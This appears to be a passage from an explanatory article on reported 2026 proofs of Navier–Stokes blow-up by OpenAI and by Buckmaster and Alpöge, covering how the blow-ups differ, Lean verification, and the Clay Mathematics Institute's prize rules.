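On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted their proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. Their flow shrinks differently from OpenAI's vortex. It is discretely self-similar, meaning it repeatedly returns to exactly the same shape, each time smaller and faster by a fixed factor.

Its speed also grows at a different rate. In a Type I blow-up, the speed grows no faster than one over the square root of the time left, which is the rate expected from the equations' scaling. Lei and Ren describe Buckmaster and Alpöge's blow-up as Type I. OpenAI's is Type II, so its speed grows faster than the Type I limit, though only slightly. In Lei and Ren's version, the speed grows at least as fast as the time left to the power $-(1+\delta)/2$, where $\delta$ is a positive number below 1/200.

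The new result answers the question most specialists cared about. It also makes the prize problem depend less on the exact wording of OpenAI's formal statement. Statements C and D both allow a force of zero, so a blow-up without a force separately proves at least one of them.

Outsiders can't yet repeat the whole check. The *Notes* describe a Lean library of about 600,000 lines but add that the pair had not released the numerical part of the proof. Readers need that part because, in proofs like this, a computer usually calculates an approximate flow and proves strict limits on its error, and mathematicians then use those results to show that an exact solution lies close by.

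Tao listed that day's results in order of how well mathematicians had digested them. The first was a proof of unforced blow-up for the Euler equations, by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu. That proof has both a human-readable paper and a Lean version. The unforced Navier–Stokes proof came after it.

### The Clay Institute's position

Mathematical organizations responded to OpenAI's result within days. On 10 September, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the announcement a milestone, partly because of how mathematicians and AI models had worked together to produce the paper. The next day, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) welcomed the news that the problem "has apparently been settled." The institute hoped that studying the proof would lead to new human understanding, and said its process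 for judging solutions and assigning credit was deliberately unhurried.

The Clay Mathematics Institute restated its position on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). It acknowledged that it had written the prize rules when computers and formal verification were far less advanced, but it kept the principles behind the rules. Those principles concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding." A Lean proof can establish that a theorem is correct, but the prize also requires mathematicians to understand and accept the proof.

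OpenAI's result is at an early stage of that process. According to 科学なるほど新聞's *ミレニアム懸賞問題とは？* (2026), a Japanese explainer, the institute's website in November listed Navier–Stokes as "Active", separately from the problems it calls "Unsolved". The English edition, Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems?* (2026), explains that a solution must first appear in a refereed journal or something similar. The two-year wait starts only after publication, and a committee of experts then examines the solution. If a journal published a proof in early 2027, the institute could not award the prize before early 2029.

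The only Millennium Prize awarded so far took longer than the minimum wait. Grigori Perelman began posting his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002, and the institute awarded the prize in 2010. In between, other mathematicians wrote long explanations of his work, including a book. Lei and Ren's papers similarly explain the Navier–Stokes proof, and they appeared within three months.

Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be a harder test of the institute's principles. It is reportedly about 17 million lines long and came with only a short explanatory note, so people will have to extract most of the argument from the code. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came with a paper that they could read, criticize and improve. The institute expects the path from the announcement of the Riemann proof to human understanding to be "arduous".
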